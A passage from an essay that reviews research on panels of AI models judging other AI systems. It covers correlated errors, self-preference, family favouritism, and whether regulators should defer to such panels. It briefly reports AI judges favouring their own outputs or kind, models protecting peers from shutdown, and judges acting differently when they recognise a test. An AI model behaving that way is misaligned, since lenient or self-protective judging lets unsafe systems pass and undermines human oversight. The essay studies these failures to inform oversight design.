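Kohli tested a panel of nine judges, rather than pairs of models. The judges came from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. An existing dataset had 100 people's answers for every item, and Kohli counted the most common answer as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items in equal shares from those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

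The judges were individually right between 64% and 72% of the time. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Putting the average into the formula for the effective number of votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The first five judges supplied an average of 1.96 of those votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

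The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated what independent judges would have achieved by measuring how often each judge gave each wrong answer on easy, medium and hard items, then simulating votes with those error rates but no link between the judges. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. Condorcet's two-answer formula gives only 87% for nine independent voters with the judges' average accuracy of 67.5%. The simulated panel did better because there were three possible answers, so wrong votes could split between two of them and the right answer could win with only four votes out of nine. A vote between "safe" and "unsafe" would not have this advantage.

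All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. But a body that should withdraw any system with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe could not rely on a unanimous "safe" vote if such votes were wrong 9% of the time.

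The difficulty of the items, as measured by how much people disagreed about them, explains only a little of the 0.391 average correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

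The panel became slightly more accurate when Kohli removed any one of six particular judges. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, but even that is only just distinguishable from chance.

### How far to trust the result

The study treats the answer most people gave as correct, but on some items that was barely a majority. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. In some of these cases the models may have been right, or there may have been no right answer. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, which offer the cleanest check, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes, implying a correlation of about 0.30. Doubtful items therefore seem to make the judges' errors look somewhat more correlated than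 they are, but they don't explain all of the correlation.

Kohli also tried RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses and a fixed answer key determines which is better. The panel was right 92.7% of the time but was worth only 1.99 votes. Using a fixed key avoids relying on a crowd's majority, but when judges are this accurate, a few mistakes in the key can look like shared errors. If three judges each err independently on 5% of items and the key is wrong on 4%, all three will usually be marked wrong on the items with a faulty key, and their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.40. The same problem may explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors.

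The study's comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. It reports that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three language datasets, about twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled answers, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. For a fair comparison with the nine-member AI panel, the human figures should be lowered to between about 3.9 and 5.5. Drawing labels separately for each item also removes any tendency of particular people to err together across many items. Most importantly, the people's own majority defined the right answer, so a misconception that most of them shared would count as correct. The comparison suggests that people differ more than these models do, but a regulator can't use it to determine how many independent votes a real citizens' assembly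 would cast.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but the operator would need the correct answers to know which judge that was. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B came first in the main test, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on a similar dataset (84.2%, compared with 77.7% for the panel) and on RewardBench. In the main test, the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points, so someone who had to choose a judge at random would have done better, on average, to use the panel. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues had also compared their panels with the average judge.

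A panel can outperform its best judge even when the judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

### Safety judgements and newer models

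Deciding whether one sentence implies another is very different from deciding whether an AI system is safe. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) includes a task closer to the safety decision, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset in which judges pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made by giving two prompts to each of five small models, were worth 2.9 votes on this dataset and 3.5 on RewardBench.

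They also tested three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On the safety pairs the correlation was 0.60, again equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and average accuracy was only 71%. Their majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 68%, though with 300 pairs the difference could be chance. Faulty or disputable labels may inflate the correlation here too. If the three models share a view of safety that the labellers did not hold, the study counts that as a shared error, and a regulator who wants the public's view would also consider it an error.

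The strong and weak models made different mistakes. On RewardBench, the errors of a leading model and a small one were barely correlated (0.07). Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones and roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety pairs, the majority vote of this mixed panel was 71.3% accurate, the highest of any panel they tried. On RewardBench it was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding weaker judges can therefore bring in independent information and still lower accuracy.

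A low correlation does not guarantee safety either. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on items where judges strongly biased towards one position on the page had favoured the rejected response. As they raised the share of such items to 20%, the panel's majority became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. A group of judges can fail together on a particular kind of case while the panel's average correlation stays low.

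*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at spotting openly harmful content, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges' level of disagreement also varied by safety criterion, so a correlation measured on one kind of harm may not apply to another. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that when judges' scores are averaged, a judge that regularly misses serious failures raises the panel's score. It cites a study of safety for people with psychosis in which the best single judge reached a kappa of 0.75 and the jury reached 0.74.

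### Does it help to mix model families?

An operator could solve the problem of shared errors by choosing one judge from each model family if models from the same family made the same mistakes and models from different families did not. There is some evidence for the first condition. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) estimates how strongly pairs of judges' votes move together after accounting for the true label and the other judges' votes. This measure, called a coupling, is on a different scale from an error correlation. In the version shown at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the average coupling on toxicity ratings was 0.44 between Anthropic models, 0.49 between Meta models and 0.57 between DeepSeek models, compared with 0.30 between models from different families.

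The difference was much smaller when models judged whether a passage answered a question. When they judged summaries, two DeepSeek models were slightly less strongly linked than models from different families, despite the presentation's claim that the family effect was consistent. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

Other studies found little or no family effect. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found a family effect on one dataset and the reverse on another.

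The broadest evidence comes from Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims were supported, mathematical solutions were correct, programs worked and answers were true. After adjusting for the models' ability and the task, they could not show that models from the same family were more likely to err together on bad items.

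Mixing model families is sensible, especially for toxicity, but it doesn't make the judges independent. An operator who wants judges with the same errors to share one vote would have to measure their errors, because the company name is a poor guide to which judges err alike.

### What better counting can recover

Kohli tried several alternatives to a simple majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone and weights the votes accordingly. It can go wrong when judges share errors, because their agreement makes them look reliable. In the main test it was right 70.7% of the time, less often than the simple majority. Another method weighted judges by their known accuracy and gained 0.2 points. Across four datasets, neither method recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A method that weighted judges by their correlations recovered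 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset.

Kohli concludes from this that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from the panel, but that goes too far. The effective number of votes describes a count in which every judge has the same weight, and the pattern of agreement between judges can also carry information. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges. Suppose the second and third usually agree about harmless comments and usually disagree about toxic ones. If both call a comment toxic and the first calls it harmless, the majority vote is "toxic". But the agreement between the second and third is evidence that the comment is harmless, and it can outweigh their votes.

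The method learns such patterns from the votes without seeing the correct labels. With six judges rating the toxicity of online comments, a simple majority was right 69% of the time and the fullest version of the method 79%. A simpler version, which used a weighted vote with adjusted weights and an adjusted cut-off, reached 77%, so much of the improvement may come from correcting a shared tendency among the judges to be stricter or more lenient than the human annotators. The method also learned from up to 3,000 comments. An operator could collect that many chatbot replies in an afternoon, but no regulator will have votes on 3,000 comparable AI systems.

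Li and Hai looked at the number of votes needed for approval. In their model, each judge's vote depends partly on something all the judges share and partly on something peculiar to that judge. Adding judges averages away only the second part. If each judge has accuracy *p* and the correlation between the underlying scores is *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

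where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Open-weight models from different families had an average *ρ* of about 0.6. With judges that are each right 80% of the time, an infinite panel would then still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. This *ρ* is larger than the error correlation in the earlier studies because it describes hidden scores instead of yes-or-no votes. For judges with 80% accuracy, a *ρ* of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figure.

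Setting the approval threshold according to the seriousness of false acceptance and false rejection reduced the panels' losses by 13% compared with majority voting. This method still assumed that the models' errors were independent. Accounting for shared errors as well brought the total reduction to 16%. An operator who makes only one of these changes should therefore make the first.

Li and Hai also point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than a divided vote. In an extreme case, five judges each approve safe systems 80% of the time, independently of one another. They approve unsafe systems 25% of the time, but always together, because they all make the same mistakes. A unanimous "safe" vote then occurs for 33% of safe systems and 25% of unsafe ones, so it is only weak evidence that a system is safe, while a 4–1 vote for "safe" can occur only when the system is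 safe.

Averaging scores also lets one faulty judge distort the result, though this problem is easier to fix. If two judges give a reply 8 out of 10 and a third malfunctions and returns 0, the average drops to 5.3, while the median stays at 8. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends the median to judges that rate several qualities at once, and shows that it limits the damage as long as fewer than half the judges fail. The median offers no protection when most of the panel has the same blind spot. *ROPOLL* also reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges, which means that adding judges after the second or third helps little.

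Small models have the same problem. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 of them as judges of whether answers to school-style questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. The best judge was right almost 90% of the time. Three independent judges with 89% accuracy would reach about 97% by majority vote, but juries drawn from the five best judges gained only 0.06 percentage points. According to the published scores, those five came from two model families, so every jury contained at least two models from the same family. Having judges criticise one another's verdicts over several rounds lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested.

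### New evidence instead of more votes

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, made true statements false by changing a number or a name in each, then had three small models judge the statements from memory. Compared with what independent errors would produce, all three models accepted the same false statement about 3 times as often when a number was wrong and 18 times as often when a name was wrong. An operator who sent only disputed cases to a human reviewer would have missed all of these errors, because the models agreed.

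Zhou and Lin then gave the same three judges a trusted reference text for each statement, and the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false statement. These references were the best available. With texts found by an ordinary search program, the panel still accepted fewer false statements than it had without references, but it also rejected more true ones. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which access to a developer's test results mattered more than the choice between experts and the public. But there is no reference text for judging whether a new AI system is safe. The nearest equivalent would be records of actual failures and exploits that someone has reproduced. Somebody has to collect these records before any panel can read them.

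Extra votes from AI models are easy to obtain but may add little information. Li and Hai ran the same models repeatedly with some randomness in their answers, and in the typical case the correlation between runs was almost exactly 1. A thousand runs of one such model would be worth little more than one vote. A thousand different models would be worth about 2.6 independent votes if their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges.

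## Experiments on judges that favour their own kind

Besides correlated errors, another objection to having a panel of AI models judge an AI model is the much older legal rule that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. In Dr Bonham's Case of 1610, the English judge Edward Coke applied the rule to what was in effect an expert panel, London's College of Physicians. The College had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and it kept half of such fines. Its members knew far more about medicine than any court did, but Coke held that they could not be both judges and parties.

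James Madison extended the rule to groups in the tenth essay of *The Federalist*, published in 1787. He argued that self-interest makes a man unfit to judge his own case, and a body of men even less fit. His example was a law on private debts, where creditors and debtors would both vote on their own claims. Madison accepted that legislatures cannot avoid this, since their members always belong to some of the groups their laws affect. His remedy was a republic so large and varied that no single interest could easily form a majority. In 1789 he also proposed delaying any change in congressional pay until after an election, and this became the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992.

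A court that defers to a large legislature on most questions has less reason to defer when legislators vote on their own pay. AI models that voted on whether an AI model is safe would be in a similar position if they showed own-kind partiality, a judge's tendency to rate members of its own group more favourably than they deserve. This partiality doesn't require self-interest or loyalty, because a judge that merely finds familiar reasoning more convincing could give the same verdicts as one that wanted to protect its own group.

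### Human judges and cases assigned at random

Partiality is hard to measure in ordinary court records, because judges from different groups may hear different kinds of case. Random assignment removes this problem. *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism* (Shayo and Zussman, 2011) used Israeli small claims cases from 2000 to 2004, which were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. Judges favoured members of their own group despite a strong norm against discrimination. The bias was closely associated with the intensity of terrorism near the court in the previous year, so a judge's partiality may grow when events make group membership more prominent. Kenyan judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant an appeal from someone of their own ethnic group, according to *Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making*.

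In other courts, judges show little bias or are harsher on their own group. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5 million criminal cases and found that sharing a judge's gender, religion or last name made almost no difference to defendants overall. The exceptions were a small religious bias during Ramadan and some favour towards defendants who shared a rare last name with the judge. *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias* (Depew, Eren and Mocan) found that juveniles in one American state were more likely to be locked up, and for longer, when they were randomly assigned a judge of their own race. Israeli driving examiners have favoured their own ethnic group and disfavoured their own sex, so a judge may favour one group she belongs to and disfavour another.

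Individual judges can also be very partial even when the average bias across judges is near zero. In *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, Yoresh and Zou compared judges within the same Indian courts. Defendants who shared the judge's religion were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be acquitted by a judge at the 75th percentile of bias than by one at the 25th, a difference equal to 45% of the average acquittal rate.

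These differences matter when designing a large body. If some members are biased towards a group and others against it, their biases tend to cancel out as the body grows, much as independent errors do, but a bias that all members share remains at any size.

### Why partiality is worse than ignorance

Suppose that AI voters are right about 95% of safe systems but only 40% of unsafe ones, because they go easy on their own kind. If 80% of systems are safe, their average competence is

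0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84.

A larger panel of such voters catches fewer unsafe systems, even if their errors are independent, because they are usually wrong about those systems. A regulator who knew only this figure might wrongly expect a large panel to be almost infallible.

They can be compared with impartial voters who know very little, each of whom is right 60% of the time, whether a system is safe or unsafe.

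| | One voter | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial voters: unsafe systems caught | 40% | 27% | 2% |
| Partial voters: all systems judged correctly | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| Ignorant voters: unsafe systems caught | 60% | 73% | 98% |
| Ignorant voters: all systems judged correctly | 60% | 73% | 98% |

A single biased voter is right far more often than a single ignorant one, but a large body of ignorant voters is much better at catching unsafe systems than a large body of biased ones. Even voters who tossed coins would catch half of the unsafe systems, however many took part.

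Overall accuracy can hide the damage. It rises slightly when the biased panel grows from one voter to nine, because false alarms almost disappear, so someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the extra voters had helped.

### Preference for similar models

Do AI judges favour their own kind? Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started with the broadest version of the question, whether judges favour any model that resembles them. They could not use raw agreement between two models as the measure of resemblance. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both will be right that often. So the researchers corrected for chance:

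similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that make different mistakes count as less alike than two that make the same mistake.

Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions. They had no answer key, so they relied on what they knew. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84.

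Some of this preference was deserved, since good judges tend to resemble good models. Goel and colleagues measured each model's accuracy by having the same 39 models answer the questions in multiple-choice form. When they held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51% against 41%).

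A judge without an answer key will tend to accept a mistake that it would have made itself. The shared errors found in panels of AI models may therefore be enough to explain why judges favour similar models. This would make the bias harder to prevent, because excluding a developer's own models from the panel can still leave a rival company's model that makes the same mistakes.

### Family preference

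*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Its main contribution is to show how easily a preference for good answers can be mistaken for favouritism. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgements. No judge compared answers it had written itself.

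The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more support than the judges from other families did. Counting a tie as half a win, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the available support, while judges from the other three families gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Comparing only the scores that a single judge gave to different families would suggest a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge, which gave the other families an average of 46%, and none for the Yi judge, which gave the other families about the same as its own. That comparison doesn't account for how other judges rated the same answers.

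When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' views of the same family in this way, all four families showed a preference for their own kind, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7. Controlling for quality with the verdicts of two human annotators did not reduce the effect. However, the annotators agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of items, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

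Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The researchers measured how predictable each text was to each judge, and answers from the judge's own family were roughly twice as predictable per token (a word or part of one). Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This is what you would expect if judges reward writing that resembles their own, but it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

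These judges were fairly weak. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families.

A preference of 6.7 points often matters little in a single judge, but it can decide the result in a large body. Suppose impartial voters would each catch 55% of unsafe systems, and partiality lowers this by 6.7 points to 48.3%. A majority vote among 101 of them would then catch 37% of unsafe systems instead of 84%. If each voter started at 80%, the same loss would hardly matter. These figures are only an illustration, because choosing between two answers is a different task from clearing a system.

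### Preference for one's own answers

Stronger models have the same tendency in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with their authorship hidden. For every answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by its author. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, a model could not appear biased merely by writing well.

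All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the published win rates, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

About an eighth of the average gap arises because each of the other seven judges promotes its own answer, which pushes the rest down a little. But the measure can also understate the partiality of a model whose answers are good. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its gap could hardly have been larger.

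Hiding the authors' names seems to do almost nothing to prevent this favouritism. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average gap shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning, which remain visible when names are hidden. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference either. In a second test, on consultations with a simulated patient, the gap was smaller but still between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

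An important gap in the study is that doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. The results therefore show that the models disagree in a self-serving direction, but not which of them is right. The numbers would be the same if GPT-5.6 Sol had recognised medical merits that the other seven overlooked.

### How much of the preference do models deserve?

Questions with checkable answers can show whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They focused on cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When the largest Qwen model preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Models that were better at solving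 problems also tended to be better at judging solutions, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

This defence of self-preference is weaker than it looks, because a judge that always voted for itself would also be right most of the time if it usually had the correct answer. When its own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, the same Qwen model still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. In such cases, stronger models tended to favour themselves more than weaker ones did, although they made fewer mistakes overall. Like the voters with 84% average competence, such a judge has a good overall record but does badly on the cases where someone needs to overrule it.

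Someone who cannot solve a problem often cannot tell which of two solutions is right, so a judge may choose its own wrong answer without favouring its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated self-preference from this inability by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, self-preference could not be the reason.

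They repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference those methods had measured exceeded the new baseline. In one set of news summaries, GPT-4 was about 18 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Some larger models still favoured themselves. Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer on factual questions, and the largest Qwen model was 20 points more likely to do so in mathematics, though the Qwen figure comes from only 20 problems. Chen and colleagues found that judges' harmful self-preference was lower when they reasoned at length before deciding, but Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects.

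Roytburg and colleagues make a good case that researchers had exaggerated self-preference, but their result is much less reassuring about the verdicts, because the judges still chose the wrong answers. It makes no difference to the owner of a hospital's computers whether a panel missed a flaw through favouritism or because it was unable to see it. The explanation does affect the remedy, because excluding a model from its own case would remove favouritism but not the inability to see flaws.

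Two other studies separate favouritism from quality statistically. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers and had nine models rate the same answers. They then estimated how much each model raised the scores of its own answers, after adjusting for the human ratings and the model's overall leniency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves and their families, two older Claude models showed almost no preference for themselves, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

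The clearest negative result comes from *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well 25 models support people in a crisis. After a correction for leniency, none of its three judges showed a material preference for its own model family. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, had appeared to favour its own family because it was lenient towards nearly every model.

This result may conflict with the medical one partly because scoring answers and ranking them can measure different things. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge gives every answer a low score but still ranks its own first.

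A vote on safety is closer to a mark than to a ranking, because the body has to decide whether one system meets a standard. General leniency does no harm in a ranking, where it helps every candidate equally, but in a safety vote it leads directly to unsafe systems being approved. So although the correction clears Maverick of favouring its family, it leaves a general leniency that a regulator would have good reason to worry about.

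### Partiality towards AI as such

All these experiments compare AI models with other AI models, so they can detect rival factions among the models but not a partiality towards AI that all the judges share. If every judge were equally generous to every model, comparing the judges would not reveal the bias, and correcting for general leniency would remove the evidence of it. An electorate made up entirely of AI models might have this shared partiality, which is closer to Madison's worry about a body that is both judge and party.

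The evidence on whether AI judges favour their own kind is thin. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges tended to prefer clinical answers written by AI models to those written by people. The preference seemed to depend more on length and wording than on recognising the author. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate their own actions as safer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown. A later replication found no significant difference in how models protected AI and human peers, which counts against loyalty to AI as the explanation. But a judge that is too protective of everyone could still leave a dangerous system in use.

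### Inside knowledge and human stakes

A defender of AI voters can reply that members of a group may know more about their own kind than outsiders do. Doctors sit on the boards that discipline doctors, partly because outsiders often cannot tell a reasonable decision from a negligent one. An AI model might likewise recognise a weakness in a related model that a person would not think to look for. Chen and colleagues' finding that better solvers are better judges supports this. Members of a group can also be harder on their own, as the American juvenile courts show.

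The reply is a better argument for listening to AI models than for giving them a majority. A human panel can use the models' knowledge by hearing what they have found before it votes. The panel would also have reason to give more weight to a model's judgment that a system is unsafe than to a judgment that it is safe. In the example of the partial voters, 40% vote "unsafe" when a system is unsafe and 5% do when it is safe, so an "unsafe" vote multiplies the odds of danger by 8. A "safe" vote divides those odds by only about 1.6, because 95% vote "safe" when the system is safe and 60% still do when it is unsafe. One "unsafe" vote therefore outweighs four independent "safe" votes. Courts similarly give more weight to testimony that goes against the witness's own side.

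The other reply is that humans have stakes in AI too. An investor may lose money if a regulator withdraws a model, a translator may want it withdrawn because it threatens her job, and a clinic may depend on it. Evaluators often need the developer's goodwill. If having an interest disqualified a voter, hardly anyone could vote on a system with hundreds of millions of users.

Madison conceded this point about legislatures, and his answer still works reasonably well here. People's interests in an AI system differ, so a large and varied body is likely to include some who would gain from a false clearance and others who would gain from a false alarm. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would include both groups in roughly the same proportions as the population. Nobody has shown that AI voters would divide in the same way over an AI system.

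Humans could also share a bias against AI. If most people feared it more than the evidence warranted, a large human body would produce many false alarms, and adding more people would make this worse. Whether such a body would do more harm than a lenient one depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Where a false clearance could be catastrophic, excessive suspicion is probably less harmful, but it would still hurt patients and defenders who lost a useful system.

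### Premises for deferring to AI voters

The informational argument for deferring to human voters extends to AI voters only if someone has already set the acceptable risk, so that the vote has a correct answer. The AI voters must also be right more often than wrong about unsafe systems as well as safe ones, including when a system comes from their own family or closely resembles them.

The voters' errors must also be mostly unrelated. Partiality can link them, since voters who are all lenient for the same reason will clear the same unsafe systems.

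The votes must reflect what the voters have found. If a model judges honestly when it recognises a test but protects other systems when it doesn't recognise one, its record is weak evidence of how it will judge in future. This problem is less serious for a human assembly, because its members have varied motives and no common training that could have given them all the same hidden habit.

Finally, nobody with an interest in the verdict should choose the voters. An operator can add, drop or copy AI voters in minutes, whereas the law fixes who may vote in a human election. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of a panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, which suggests how much an operator could manipulate the verdict by choosing the voters.

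No study described here shows that AI voters meet the competence premise when they judge whole systems, and the premise that their errors are mostly unrelated looks false for current models. A court or regulator therefore has no good reason at present to defer to a panel of AI judges because of its size. It could have reason to trust a small panel that had done well on known cases, but that reason would be the panel's record and would have little to do with the number of votes.

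### What mixed bodies and known cases can repair

The simplest solution is to bar models from judging any model in their own family, as a human judge would withdraw from a relative's case. This addresses self-preference and family preference, the best-documented kinds of partiality. It doesn't address leniency towards AI in general, or judges from rival companies that make the same mistakes as the model under review.

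Adding AI models to a body of people can make its verdicts worse, even though a mixed body may seem fairer. Suppose that 51 people are each right 70% of the time about both safe and unsafe systems, and that they err independently. Their majority catches 99.9% of unsafe systems. If 50 of the partial AI voters join them, each catching 40%, the combined majority catches only about 86%. If AI models cast more than two-thirds of the votes, then on average most votes on an unsafe system are "safe", and enlarging the body in the same proportions makes it even less likely to catch one. Real people also share errors, so 99.9% is too optimistic, but the AI voters would still push the verdict on an unsafe system towards "safe".

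Counting the two groups separately avoids this. A system could stay in use only if a majority of the people cleared it and the AI models raised too few alarms to justify withdrawal. The AI models could then add warnings but could not keep a system in use that the people had not cleared. This rule would cause some additional false alarms, and the number would depend on how many "unsafe" votes from the AI group it takes to withdraw a system.

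Tests on systems of known safety would help to set that number. If a regulator knew that her nine AI voters each flagged 5% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, she could require two "unsafe" votes for withdrawal instead of five. If the voters erred independently, the panel would then catch 93% of unsafe systems and reject 7% of safe ones. Partiality is therefore fairly easy to correct if its size is known and steady. But if all nine voters miss the same 60% of unsafe systems, no voting rule will let the panel catch more than 40%.

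Such tests need far fewer cases to expose a bad panel than to expose a bad voter. A regulator would need about 100 unsafe systems to show with reasonable confidence that a voter who catches 40% of them does worse than a coin. A majority of 101 such voters would probably miss all of the first five, while a panel that caught at least half of all unsafe systems would miss all five at most about 3% of the time. It therefore makes sense to test the whole panel as well as its members.

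However, known cases are hard to find. The systems known to be unsafe are mostly those whose failures became public, and a judge's training data may include reports of them. Testers could instead plant faults in models that otherwise seem safe, but success would show only that a panel can find the kinds of fault testers know how to plant.

Planted faults would also allow a direct test of partiality. A tester could put the same fault into a model from the judge's own family and into an unrelated one, and compare how often the judge caught it. To test for partiality towards AI in general, she could show the panel the same dangerous conduct twice, attributed once to a person and once to an AI model. She would have to repeat these tests whenever a developer updated one of the judges, since an update could unintentionally change its leanings.
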